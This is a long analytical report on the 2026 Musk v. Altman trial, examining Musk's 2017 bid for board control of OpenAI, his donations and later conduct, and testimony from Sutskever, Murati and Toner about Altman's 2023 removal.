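| First expansion target | 4 of 12 | 7 | Can do neither alone |
| Larger target | 4 of 16 | 9 | Can do neither alone |

Sutskever's offer would have required Musk to persuade at least one co-founder, while on Musk's proposed initial board, all three together couldn't have stopped him. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) mentions only his four seats on a board of 12, omitting the initial stage when he could have decided everything.

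Musk told Sutskever that good boards almost never have a contested decision decided by one vote, so the number of seats each side held was almost certainly "a moot point". If he believed that, he should have been satisfied with three of the six seats.

### Would Musk's control have faded?

At the trial, Musk said he had wanted control only at the start. He testified that, since he was providing almost all the money, "it seems like initial control would make sense", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026). He said he would have lost control over time as more investors joined. Newsday (2026) reported that he compared the plan to Tesla, where he once had a majority and now has about 15 percent.

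The arithmetic partly supports him. If new investors had bought 2.4 percent of the enlarged company and Musk had bought no new shares, his 51.20 percent stake would have fallen below half. One more director would have ended his power to decide board votes alone.

But under the terms in Musk's own email, the board could add or remove a director only if "all but one" of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, six had to vote yes, so Musk could use his four votes to keep any newcomer out and stay in control for as long as he wanted. Two of his co-founders could also have blocked a newcomer, but that would have left the board at seven, with Musk still in charge.

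The email also set no date for the expansion. Brockman and Sutskever had asked in August for a guarantee that took effect after two or three years, but Musk predicted only that things would "change quickly". Even on a board of 16, his four votes could have blocked every appointment and removal. That is much less power than running the company alone, and Musk did write that if everyone else on the board was truly against him and his co-founders, "we should probably lose". He may well have meant to share power, but he hadn't committed himself to doing so.

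Tesla is a poor example for his case, since he still runs it with 15 percent.

According to Quartz (2026), Altman testified that Musk had offered only a vague promise that his share would shrink, and said, "my belief is he wanted to have long-term control". The written terms support Altman's description of the promise as vague, but his claim about Musk's intentions is an opinion, and Musk was suing him when he gave it.

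Altman also described asking what would happen to the company if Musk died. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, he recalls Musk answering that he hadn't "thought about it a ton, but maybe I should pass it to my children". OpenAI had told a similar story in January 2026. Both accounts come from Musk's opponents more than eight years later, and by Altman's account Musk gave an offhand answer to a question he hadn't considered much. If the exchange happened, it suggests that Musk had no definite plan for giving up control.

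Musk's reasons for wanting control are better documented. He testified that he "needed to make sure it would go in the right direction", according to *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s court battle*. In August 2017, Zilis told Birchall that Musk wanted control "to prevent this from going squirrely". OpenAI says Musk also said he had been burned before by not having control.

### The "AGI dictatorship" email

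On 20 September, a week after Musk's email about the board, Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman their "Honest Thoughts" message. They wrote that the company's structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they had neglected the problem because planning for success had seemed "hubristic". They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI.

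Their case against Musk's terms has three parts.

They first feared that Musk, who had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". This concern applies even if Musk was sincere. A person who plans to give up power in three years will have to decide again when the time comes, and by then the power may be worth far more. He may also have new reasons to keep it, such as a dangerous rival or doubts about his successors. If nobody can force him to keep the promise, his sincerity now offers little protection. As evidence of how much control mattered to Musk, they noted that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he told them he hated being a chief executive.

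They then rejected his answer that they could always quit. Quitting was a real threat in 2017, because OpenAI had few leading researchers and would struggle without them. But once the company was on track to AGI, they wrote, it would be "much more important than any individual". By then it would have the computers, the software and a large staff, so Musk could do without them, and their leverage would shrink as the danger got closer.

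In the third part, they shared Musk's worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that it was therefore "a bad idea" to set up the company in a way that would let Musk make himself a dictator, especially when they could create some other structure.

This is a strong argument against the terms Musk had proposed. It applies whether he would be a better or worse ruler than Hassabis, because the objection is to anyone having that much unchecked power. Its weakness is that they didn't describe the "other structure". Someone can still take control of an independent board later, or the board can be too divided to stop something dangerous. Musk could also fairly ask why he should provide most of the money for a company that others might take in a direction he thought unsafe. But the August conditions would have met much of the objection while leaving him in charge at first,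 because they included a fixed end to his control and a way to overrule him in an emergency.

Brockman's diary entry from that month, quoted by Fortune (2026), shows that he and Sutskever also had money at stake. But what they hoped to earn does not affect whether their argument about control is sound.

They also raised a smaller worry about Cerebras, the chip start-up they had discussed buying. They expected Musk to buy it through Tesla, whose duty to its shareholders didn't match OpenAI's mission.

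### Their doubts about Altman

In a section of the same email addressed to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman praised his judgement about the company's structure and called him a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk. They admitted they had been ready to sweep the question of long-term control "under the rug while Sam stood his ground".

But they hadn't been able to fully trust Altman either, because they didn't understand his "cost function". In machine learning, this is the measure a system is trained to reduce, and they meant that they couldn't tell what he was trying to achieve. They didn't understand why he cared so much about becoming chief executive, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals".

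ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts that Musk wanted the same job. When his lawyer asked him at the trial who would hold the title, though, he answered, "I don't recall." Sutskever and Brockman objected to the formal power Musk would have, whereas with Altman they questioned his motives. Under the terms then under discussion, Altman would have had 11 percent of the shares and one board seat, which gave him no comparable path to sole control. Sutskever raised the question of trusting Altman again in 2023.

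The Verge's summary of the exhibit puts Musk and Altman "essentially on one side" of the negotiation. That is hard to reconcile with the email, whose writers credit Altman with resisting Musk on control when they would not.

### The replies

Musk replied nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw," he wrote, in the copy published by Internal Tech Emails. He told them to leave or to stay with OpenAI as a nonprofit. Without a firm commitment from them, he said, he was "just being a fool" providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Within the hour he added that the earlier offer was "no longer on the table".

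Musk didn't address the argument about control. He wrote as though Sutskever and Brockman had threatened to use his money and then leave, when they had offered to give up their equity. He kept to this view at the trial, where he testified that their real aim was a for-profit company in which they held "as much shareholder ownership as possible". He also said that they had gone back on an agreement and "were frankly not being entirely honest with me".

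Musk's complaint about honesty has some support. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in the email that they "did not speak our full truth during the negotiation", and a week earlier Musk had written that he had "a really good feeling about this". They wrote that they had been afraid to raise their concerns with him, but Zilis had already sent him the main one in August, so he can't have been entirely surprised.

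Musk also testified that Altman at first supported Musk's majority and then, as Musk understood it, persuaded Brockman and Sutskever to oppose it. The line about Altman standing his ground suggests that Altman may have influenced them. But they had called the ban on one-person control non-negotiable more than three weeks earlier, and if they were acting on Altman's instructions, they would be unlikely to question his motives in the same email.

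Brockman, who like Altman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit, gave a more dramatic account of the dispute. He told the jury that Musk stormed out of a 2017 meeting after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he testified, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*.

Altman wrote back the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. But on 22 September Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, whose messages he found inconsistent and "childish at times". She said he planned to step away for ten days to decide how much he could trust them and how much he wanted to work with them. She added that it bothered him that they had kept the whole staff informed during the negotiation, because he thought this distracted people. Zilis recorded no answer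 from Altman to their questions about his motives.

The argument over control continued after the return to a nonprofit. There were no shares to divide, so power now came mainly from seats on the nonprofit's board. According to OpenAI, Musk would have gained two more seats under the October terms, which Brockman and Sutskever never accepted.

### The public account of Musk's departure

When Musk left the board on 20 February 2018, OpenAI said publicly that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would remove a potential future conflict of interest.

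According to OpenAI's later account, after the September talks failed, Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla with an immediate budget of $1 billion, and the team refused. He then planned to pursue AGI at Tesla himself, which would have created a conflict of interest because he would have been building a competitor while serving as a director of OpenAI.

But Musk also thought OpenAI was going to fail. In his "certain failure" email of 31 January, he told his co-founders that unless they fixed things he would cut his involvement to "near zero" and "publicly reduce my association". He called the board "very weak" and refused to stay in a position where "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality". So he was still unhappy about his influence four months after the fight over board seats. OpenAI overstates his position in its timeline when it says he predicted failure "unless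 we merged into Tesla", because his email also named a major expansion of OpenAI as a possible path. He called Tesla the only path the next day.

Musk explained the decision most clearly in a November 2018 email to Gabe Newell, who runs the video game company Valve and was an informal adviser to OpenAI. He wrote that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could find the resources to be an effective counterweight to Google and had "decided to attempt that through Tesla instead". Musk also suggested that they talk about Tesla's plans, so he had a reason to make OpenAI's prospects sound poor. Still, he had told his co-founders the same thing in January.

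OpenAI's public explanation therefore left out Musk's belief that OpenAI couldn't compete, but didn't contradict it. Because the announcement was OpenAI's, it can't show what Musk himself would have told the public. The omission mattered to anyone thinking of giving money to OpenAI or working there, because Musk was its largest donor and, by Brockman's notes, had supplied about 70 percent of the cash. The staff heard more than the public did. According to OpenAI, Musk told them at his farewell meeting that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla because he believed no other organisation could raise enough money.

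## Elon Musk's conduct toward OpenAI and his public safety advocacy

Four days before his farewell meeting with OpenAI's staff, Musk told Zilis he would "actively try" to move three or four of them to Tesla. She had asked whether to stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he told her to.

In public, Musk has long warned about AI and who might control it. He has signed open letters, attacked OpenAI for its closeness to Microsoft, and told a jury that AI could kill everyone.

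| Period | In public | Behind the scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tells a journalist that no one company or person should control AI's power | Assures a supplier that OpenAI is "unaffiliated with Tesla" |
| June 2017 to February 2018 | Serves as OpenAI's co-chair, then leaves over what OpenAI calls a potential conflict with Tesla | Hires Karpathy, holds back a $5 million gift, proposes that Tesla absorb OpenAI and plans to recruit more of its staff |
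| 2020 | Posts that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" | Tells Altman to "at least change the name" |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Complains that a charity he funded became a $30 billion company, and signs a letter calling for a pause in AI training | Calls OpenAI's valuation a "bait and switch", tells Altman that civilization is at stake, and forms xAI |
| 2024 and 2025 | Sues to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company | Asks Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, to join a bid for OpenAI's technology |
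| April 2026 | Testifies about the danger of AI | Warns Brockman that he and Altman will be the "most hated men in America" |

### Recruiting from OpenAI

In April 2016 Musk asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, to sell OpenAI one of Nvidia's first new supercomputers. According to The Verge, he stressed that OpenAI was not affiliated with Tesla and that its goal was "safe AGI (and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions)". Huang promised that OpenAI would get an early machine.

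OpenAI says that less than a year later, in early 2017, Musk asked for a team of its researchers to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and that Karpathy, Sutskever, Brockman and Scott Gray spent significant time on it. OpenAI is Musk's opponent, but a message from Musk supports its account of what happened next. In June he wrote that he had hired Karpathy to run Tesla Vision. "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me," he added, "but it had to be done". He was still OpenAI's co-chair and knew his colleagues would see the move as a serious loss.

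In October 2017, Musk told Ben Rapoport, a co-founder of Neuralink, to hire "independently or directly from OpenAI". By OpenAI's account, that same month he wanted Brockman and Sutskever to promise that if they left OpenAI, they would not recruit its people, a restriction he did not apply to his own companies.

Others besides Musk mixed OpenAI with their other interests. In 2016 OpenAI asked to use spare space in its building for some start-ups from Y Combinator, Altman's firm. Musk complained that Y Combinator might be treating OpenAI as "an extension". He ruled out any "YC stuff" but wanted part of the building for Neuralink. Because he was paying the rent, he had a fair claim to the space, but that didn't entitle him to use OpenAI's staff.

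### The withheld gift

In February 2016 Musk agreed to give OpenAI $20 million a year for three years, which his office paid in quarterly gifts of $5 million. He took the commitment seriously at first. That July he misunderstood a message from Birchall and thought none of the money had reached OpenAI. "My credibility is at stake here," he wrote. Birchall then explained that the money had gone through another charity.

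In late August 2017, during the talks over the for-profit company, Birchall told Musk that he had "held off" on the latest gift and asked whether to keep holding it. Musk said yes. When Musk told his co-founders on 20 September that he would no longer fund OpenAI unless they committed to stay, he had been withholding his largest regular payment for at least about three weeks.

OpenAI presents this as pressure. In a March 2024 statement quoted by Electrek (2024), the company said that Musk withheld funding in the middle of the discussions and that Reid Hoffman "bridged the gap" to cover salaries. Musk expected to invest in the new company, so he may also not have wanted to keep donating to the old one. Birchall seems to have stopped the payment before asking, so the exchange doesn't show whether Musk planned it as leverage. But Musk knew he was bargaining with people whose salaries depended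 partly on his money.

He did keep paying OpenAI's rent, which makes it harder to argue that he wanted to shut the organisation down.

### The plan to move OpenAI into Tesla

After the 2017 talks failed, Musk proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI. OpenAI says the initial budget of $1 billion would have grown exponentially.

In his January 2018 email, Karpathy explained how this might pay for AGI, comparing the plan to a two-stage rocket. Tesla had already built the first stage, a supply chain that produced cars with onboard computers and a permanent internet connection. The second stage would be full self-driving, which he expected in two to three years with OpenAI's help. Tesla would then sell many more cars and trucks, its value would rise, and it could fund AI research on Google's scale. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman and told them Karpathy was right, though Musk thought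 even Tesla had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

OpenAI's leaders had discussed the idea in early November 2017, and Brockman took notes. Altman didn't mind a separate AI effort at Tesla unless it became "weirdly competitive", and he wanted Musk to stay on the board and "not go to war". Sutskever didn't want to be "locked into something that only tesla" could use or provide (the note breaks off there). Brockman wrote that they would have preferred their own for-profit company, but that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla".

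The plan to merge OpenAI into Tesla fits Musk's fear of Google much better than his public principle that no one company should control AI. In November 2018 he told Newell of Valve that Tesla had at least a "dark horse chance to keep Google honest". But Musk ran Tesla, which had a duty to its shareholders, so the merger would have put a charity's research under his authority at a profit-seeking company. Karpathy argued for the plan on grounds of money and speed, and offered no rule for who would control AGI if it worked.

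### Zilis as a channel

Brockman and Sutskever knew that Zilis reported to Musk in 2017, because that was her job as go-between. Musk's departure changed her position, and in her February 2018 text she warned him that the "trust game is about to get tricky" and asked how to "do right by you". She also discussed whom Musk might recruit from OpenAI, writing that Sutskever was "visibly devastated" after Musk left a video meeting and that there was "some probability" Musk could get him. Musk replied that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force" if he focused on AI at Tesla.

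Two months later she told him where OpenAI expected to find its first investors. In July she sent him a single email with news of another funding round by a competitor and of the Future of Life Institute's forthcoming public letter against autonomous weapons, a cause he had publicly supported before.

Altman gave Musk some of the same information himself. He sent Musk the term sheet for the new partnership, offered to discuss Microsoft's investment, and asked for his advice. Altman also used Zilis to manage Musk. In October 2022, when she was on OpenAI's board, he asked her how to answer an angry text from Musk, and she advised him not to reply immediately. He consulted her again in February 2023 about whether to praise Musk publicly, which he later did. OpenAI credits her with helping it "navigate Elon's moods".

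Roytburg reported before the trial that OpenAI's lawyers were expected to argue that Zilis had funnelled company information to Musk while she was a director. Her February 2018 text is strong evidence that she was willing to pass him information when he left OpenAI. But The Verge's list, which stops at 1 May 2026, includes none of her messages to him after March 2019. It therefore can't show what she told him in 2022 and early 2023, when she was a director and he was about to start a competitor. According to OpenAI, she left the board as he prepared to launch xAI.

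### "Bait and switch" and "the fate of civilization"

On 23 October 2022 Altman asked Zilis for help with a text from Musk, who had read that OpenAI was in talks to get more money from Microsoft. Musk wrote that he was "disturbed" by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation. He said he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding" and called the situation "a bait and switch".

Seed, A and B rounds are a start-up's first sales of shares to investors. Musk had bought no shares in OpenAI and had turned them down when Altman offered them. The exchange with Zilis, which OpenAI published, contains the line "i don't know what he means by A and B round". One message, apparently hers, lists what might be bothering him: having no stock, still being publicly associated with the organisation he had funded, or disagreeing with its direction. Even people who knew him well couldn't tell whether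 he was complaining about money or principle. The quoted parts of his text are about money and don't mention safety.

Musk gave a different reason four months later. In February 2023, Altman wrote to him, "You're my hero," and said he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without Musk, but that it really hurt when Musk attacked the company publicly. Musk apologised for being hurtful, then wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake", as quoted by Roytburg.

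Altman wanted the attacks to stop, so his praise is weak evidence of what he thought. Musk had less reason to misrepresent his views in a private reply to someone who already knew them. His answer matches what he was saying publicly, though it also gave him a lofty excuse for attacking a company he was about to compete with.

### xAI and the call for a pause

OpenAI says Musk formed xAI on 9 March 2023, the date of the company's registration in Nevada. On 22 March he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI argues that nobody else had a system at that level, so the pause would have applied only to OpenAI.

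That goes too far, because other people signed the letter too, and the limit would have applied to Google or anyone else who tried to build something stronger. But a company founded 13 days earlier was nowhere near the limit. It could have hired, bought computers and trained its first models while the leader paused. Musk was therefore asking others for a sacrifice that his own company would not have had to make in the short term, and that might have helped it catch up.

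By the tests set out earlier, this is an omission, not a contradiction. Someone can consistently want a limit on AI training and start a company that stays within it. But his new company was relevant to judging his motives, and few readers of the letter would have checked Nevada corporate filings.

That same month, Musk posted that he was "still confused" about how a nonprofit he had funded became a for-profit worth $30 billion, and asked why everyone didn't do it if it was legal. He knew more about this than the post suggests, because Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit partnership in 2018.

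### The bid with Zuckerberg

By late 2024, Musk's lawsuit had made him and Zuckerberg allies, although their companies compete in AI. In December, Zuckerberg texted Musk that Meta had written to California's attorney general in support of the suit and that the letter had leaked, and Musk replied "Ok."

In February 2025 Musk asked Zuckerberg whether he would consider joining a group "bidding on the OpenAI IP" (intellectual property, such as software and patents). Zuckerberg suggested talking instead of texting, and Musk said he would call in the morning. xAI and several other investors then sent OpenAI a formal proposal to buy all its assets. The texts don't show that Zuckerberg took part, and The Verge doesn't name him or Meta among the bidders.

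Musk's bid doesn't flatly contradict his lawsuit. He complained that OpenAI's leaders were taking a charity's assets for private benefit, and his group offered to pay for those assets. Even if the board refused, a high offer could have helped the charity by forcing OpenAI to put a fair price on what its nonprofit was giving up in the restructuring.

A successful bid would have put the work of two leading AI companies under Musk's control, and the owner of a third might have been involved. This was an odd remedy for someone worried about concentrated power in general, but it makes more sense if he thought the power would be safer with him.

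### The text to Brockman before the trial

On 25 April 2026, two days before jury selection, Musk texted Brockman to see whether he was interested in settling. Brockman proposed that Musk drop his claims against the individual defendants. Musk replied that by the end of the week "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America", and added, "If you insist, so it will be." The Next Web reported the exchange from a court filing.

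The message reads as a threat to damage their reputations if they didn't give in, though Musk could say he was only predicting how the public would react to the evidence. It suggests that he saw the publicity of a trial as a way to put pressure on them. People who believe they have been cheated also write angry messages, so this isn't strong evidence that he is insincere about AI. The Next Web infers from his approach about a settlement that he recognised the risks of a trial, but parties often explore settling just before one.

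### Distillation and safety at xAI

Musk made his most awkward admission on 30 April, when he told OpenAI's lawyer under questioning that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. To distill a model, a company typically sends it a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called Musk's admission perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial so far.

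According to TechRound, which collected reports of his testimony, Musk first answered that AI companies generally distill one another's models. He then said that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own. Later he called it standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI". Validating a model means checking its work, which is milder than training it on a competitor's answers, so his last answer didn't justify everything he had admitted.

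Musk was under oath and his answer hurt him, so there is little reason to doubt it. "Partly" leaves open how much xAI copied, from which models, and whether it mattered to the result. Still, Karpathy had warned Musk in 2018 that a rich competitor could easily copy whatever OpenAI published. Five or more years later, xAI was learning from OpenAI's models even though OpenAI no longer shared how it built them.

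xAI has meanwhile accused OpenAI of stealing from it. Judge Rita Lin threw out its trade-secret suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). She dismissed it with prejudice, which means xAI can't file the same claims again, as Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, reported. Taking secret files is different from questioning a competitor's public chatbot, so xAI's two positions can both stand. The ruling doesn't show that xAI sued in bad faith.

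The trial revealed almost nothing about how careful xAI is. The Verge's list includes no exhibit on how the company tests its models or decides what to release, which isn't surprising because Gonzalez Rogers kept the dangers of AI out of the case. In *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, however, Ortutay (2026) quotes her telling Musk's lawyers that, "despite these risks", he was creating a company "in the exact same space". She added that some people didn't want to put humanity's future in his hands either.

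### How much Musk gave

Musk's complaint depends partly on the size of his contribution, and he has not been consistent about it.

| Figure | Where it comes from | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| About $100 million | Musk's post of March 2023 | More than double any documented total |
| Less than $45 million | OpenAI's statement of March 2024 | A ceiling that fits both figures below |
| About $44 million | Several accounts of the lawsuit | Possible, but higher than the figure Musk used in court |
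| About $38 million | Musk's testimony in 2026 | The best supported |

"I gave them $38 million of essentially free funding," Musk told the jury, as quoted in *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026). The higher figure appears in sources including the University of Sydney's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman*.

Most of the difference may come from the gift that Birchall held back. In August 2017 he told Zilis that Musk had given $15.4 million in 2016 and $16 million in 2017. The published records account for only $11.4 million of the 2017 figure. OpenAI acknowledged gifts of $5 million each in March and June, and eight months of rent at $175,000 a month adds $1.4 million. The missing $4.6 million is close to one quarterly gift, so Birchall may have counted the payment he was still holding.

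If he did, Musk had given about $27 million by the end of that August. He contributed about $1 million more in rent before he left the board and just under $10 million afterwards, for a total of almost $38 million. Including the extra gift brings the total to about $42 million, much closer to the higher figure. Adding up the entries in Exhibit 112, which lists all his contributions from May 2016 to September 2020, would check this, as The Verge gives no total for the list. Some accounts may also include the four Tesla cars, worth about $250,000, that he gave OpenAI.

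Nothing published supports Musk's figure of $100 million. Altman had suggested a commitment of that size in October 2015, so Musk may have been remembering that proposal or exaggerating. He gave less than two-thirds of the $60 million he had agreed to in 2016, and a little under 30 percent of the roughly $133 million that OpenAI received in donations through 2020. His claim to have supplied "almost all the seed" money is fairer, because he had provided about 70 percent of the cash by November 2017, according to Brockman's notes from that month. His claim to most of the "B round" is hard to defend however it is interpreted, since Microsoft was investing $1 billion by 2019.

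He also gave himself generous credit for his other contributions. He testified that he "came up with the idea" for OpenAI, but in the earliest published email, Altman proposes the lab to him.

### Fear, rivalry or both

Musk says he is trying to recover a charity. Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, got him to agree that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and X are all for-profit companies, then asked why he hadn't started a nonprofit in the eight years since leaving OpenAI. "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it," he replied, according to Ortutay. He called his companies "socially beneficial". He accepted that OpenAI could have some investors with capped profits, and objected only that a "super high" cap makes OpenAI a for-profit in practice.

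Several facts suggest that Musk's fears about AI were sincere. He gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars without receiving shares, and declined shares when OpenAI offered them. Years before he founded xAI, he expressed the same fears in private emails to people who had no power over his public image. In April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity instead of to him. In the exhibits The Verge describes, he never treats his warnings about AI as a tactic, even when writing to Zilis or Birchall, with whom he was blunt about nearly everything else.

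OpenAI says Musk is a competitor using the courts. It wrote in 2024 that "You can't sue your way to AGI", and in January 2026 it called the lawsuit part of a "strategy of harassment" meant to slow it down and help xAI. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but Musk's lawyers partly supported this claim in a 2024 filing quoted by ABC News, where they objected that OpenAI and Microsoft were building a "for-profit monopoly, one now specifically targeting xAI". Giving the damages to charity didn't remove Musk's commercial interest either, because he still wanted the court to undo OpenAI's restructuring and force out Altman and Brockman, which would have hurt xAI's strongest competitor.

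Musk had no AI laboratory to protect in 2016, so rivalry alone can't explain why he gave so much money that year. Fear of concentrated power doesn't explain enough of his later conduct, because it should have made him wary of putting OpenAI inside Tesla or combining it with xAI, and it gave him no reason to want majority control for himself. The Next Web reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, planned to sell shares to the public while leaving Musk and other insiders with most of the votes.

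The likeliest explanation is that Musk sincerely feared AGI controlled by other people and feared it much less if he controlled it himself. Someone who thinks this way would see recruiting from OpenAI, starting a competitor and trying to buy OpenAI as ways to make the world safer, and would also profit from all three. In March 2026, a month before he told jurors how dangerous AI is, Musk posted that Tesla "will be one of the companies to make AGI".

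## Testimony about Sam Altman's removal in November 2023

In 2017 Sutskever told Altman that he hadn't been able to fully trust him. In November 2023, as a director of OpenAI, Sutskever voted to fire Altman.

On 16 November 2023, four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) identifies the four as Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Toner is an AI policy researcher, McCauley is a technology entrepreneur, and D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The four also removed the other two directors, Altman and Brockman, from the board.

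In a blog post the next day, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that it had lost confidence in him, but it gave no examples. On Sunday the board added that his "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and more than 750 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within days Altman returned and most of the directors who had fired him left.

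Toner gave some of the reasons for removing Altman on a podcast in 2024. *Musk v. Altman* added sworn accounts from both sides of the dispute and messages from the weekend of the removal. Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

### Sutskever's memo

*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains extracts from Sutskever's October 2025 deposition, in which he described his part in the removal. He had been talking to the three independent directors, who didn't work for OpenAI. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo. He wrote on the first page that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was "Termination."

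He sent the memo to those three directors as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman, which Musk's lawyers didn't have at the time of the deposition.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had therefore made up his mind before he collected the screenshots, so the memo is best read as one side's case.

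Most or all of the screenshots in Ilya Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him how he knew each claim in the memo. He had written that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, based on a conversation she had with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Greg Brockman. That came from Murati too. Asked about checking it with Brockman, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

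Sutskever testified about one episode he had witnessed himself, in which Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Altman could have been lying, but a manager might also say conflicting things because he had changed his mind or wanted to avoid an unpleasant conversation. Eddy asked whether Sutskever had perceived it as lying, but Sutskever's lawyer cut off the questioning before he answered.

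He had reason to avoid criticizing OpenAI because he still had a financial interest in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought it was probably paying his legal fees. That makes it more significant that he stood by the memo as his view at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that he did so again at the trial on 11 May 2026.

Much of the memo came from Murati, so her testimony and the memo often count as one source. The directors had also heard from Murati directly, which makes this overlap less damaging to the board's decision than it looks. Toner testified that those conversations were "a significant factor" in the firing.

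### Did OpenAI skip a safety review?

The most serious safety allegation concerns OpenAI's deployment safety board (DSB), which reviewed models before release and was separate from the board of directors. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the DSB. Asked by a lawyer whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered, "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

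Sutskever's memo has a section on what appears to be the same episode, and Eddy's questions identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had never spoken to Kwon about it. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He said no new facts had changed his view, but he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

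According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made the stronger claim at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true, and Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If Turbo was the model Murati described, her testimony contradicts the claim that it was released without a safety review.

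The testimony therefore supports the claim that Altman made a false statement about whether OpenAI needed to do a review, but it doesn't show that OpenAI skipped one. Even the claim about Altman's statement is not quite certain, because Murati knew what each man had told her but may not have known what Kwon had told Altman, who could have misunderstood him.

The directors had first-hand knowledge of another failure, the lack of communication about ChatGPT's release. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Zilis, who was also a director at the time, testified that the entire board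 had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. They were complaining that nobody had told them, not that ChatGPT was dangerous.

Toner criticised the safety work itself. She compared building AI models to alchemy, said there was no clear way to test whether they are safe, and described the Deployment Safety Board's methods as having become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

### Complaints about candour and management

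Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" for the firing. She described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and "his resistance of board oversight". One example was his financial interest in an OpenAI startup fund. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) gives his lack of candour about the fund as the primary reason, which is more definite than Toner's own summary.

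Toner also had a personal reason to want Altman gone. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Altman then told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, but that director denied having said it. If the denial is accurate, Altman tried to remove a director by misquoting a colleague, which is a strong reason for directors to distrust him. Sutskever himself called publishing the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her.

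McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, spoke of "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also testified that people in the company were copying Altman's behaviour and that this had produced "a culture of lying". As an outside director, she probably knew about this culture mainly from what staff told the board.

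Murati worked with Altman every day, so she is the best witness to how he managed people. She testified that he told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). (Bloomberg reported that she accused Musk of "creating chaos", but it almost certainly meant Altman.) She called her criticism "completely management related".

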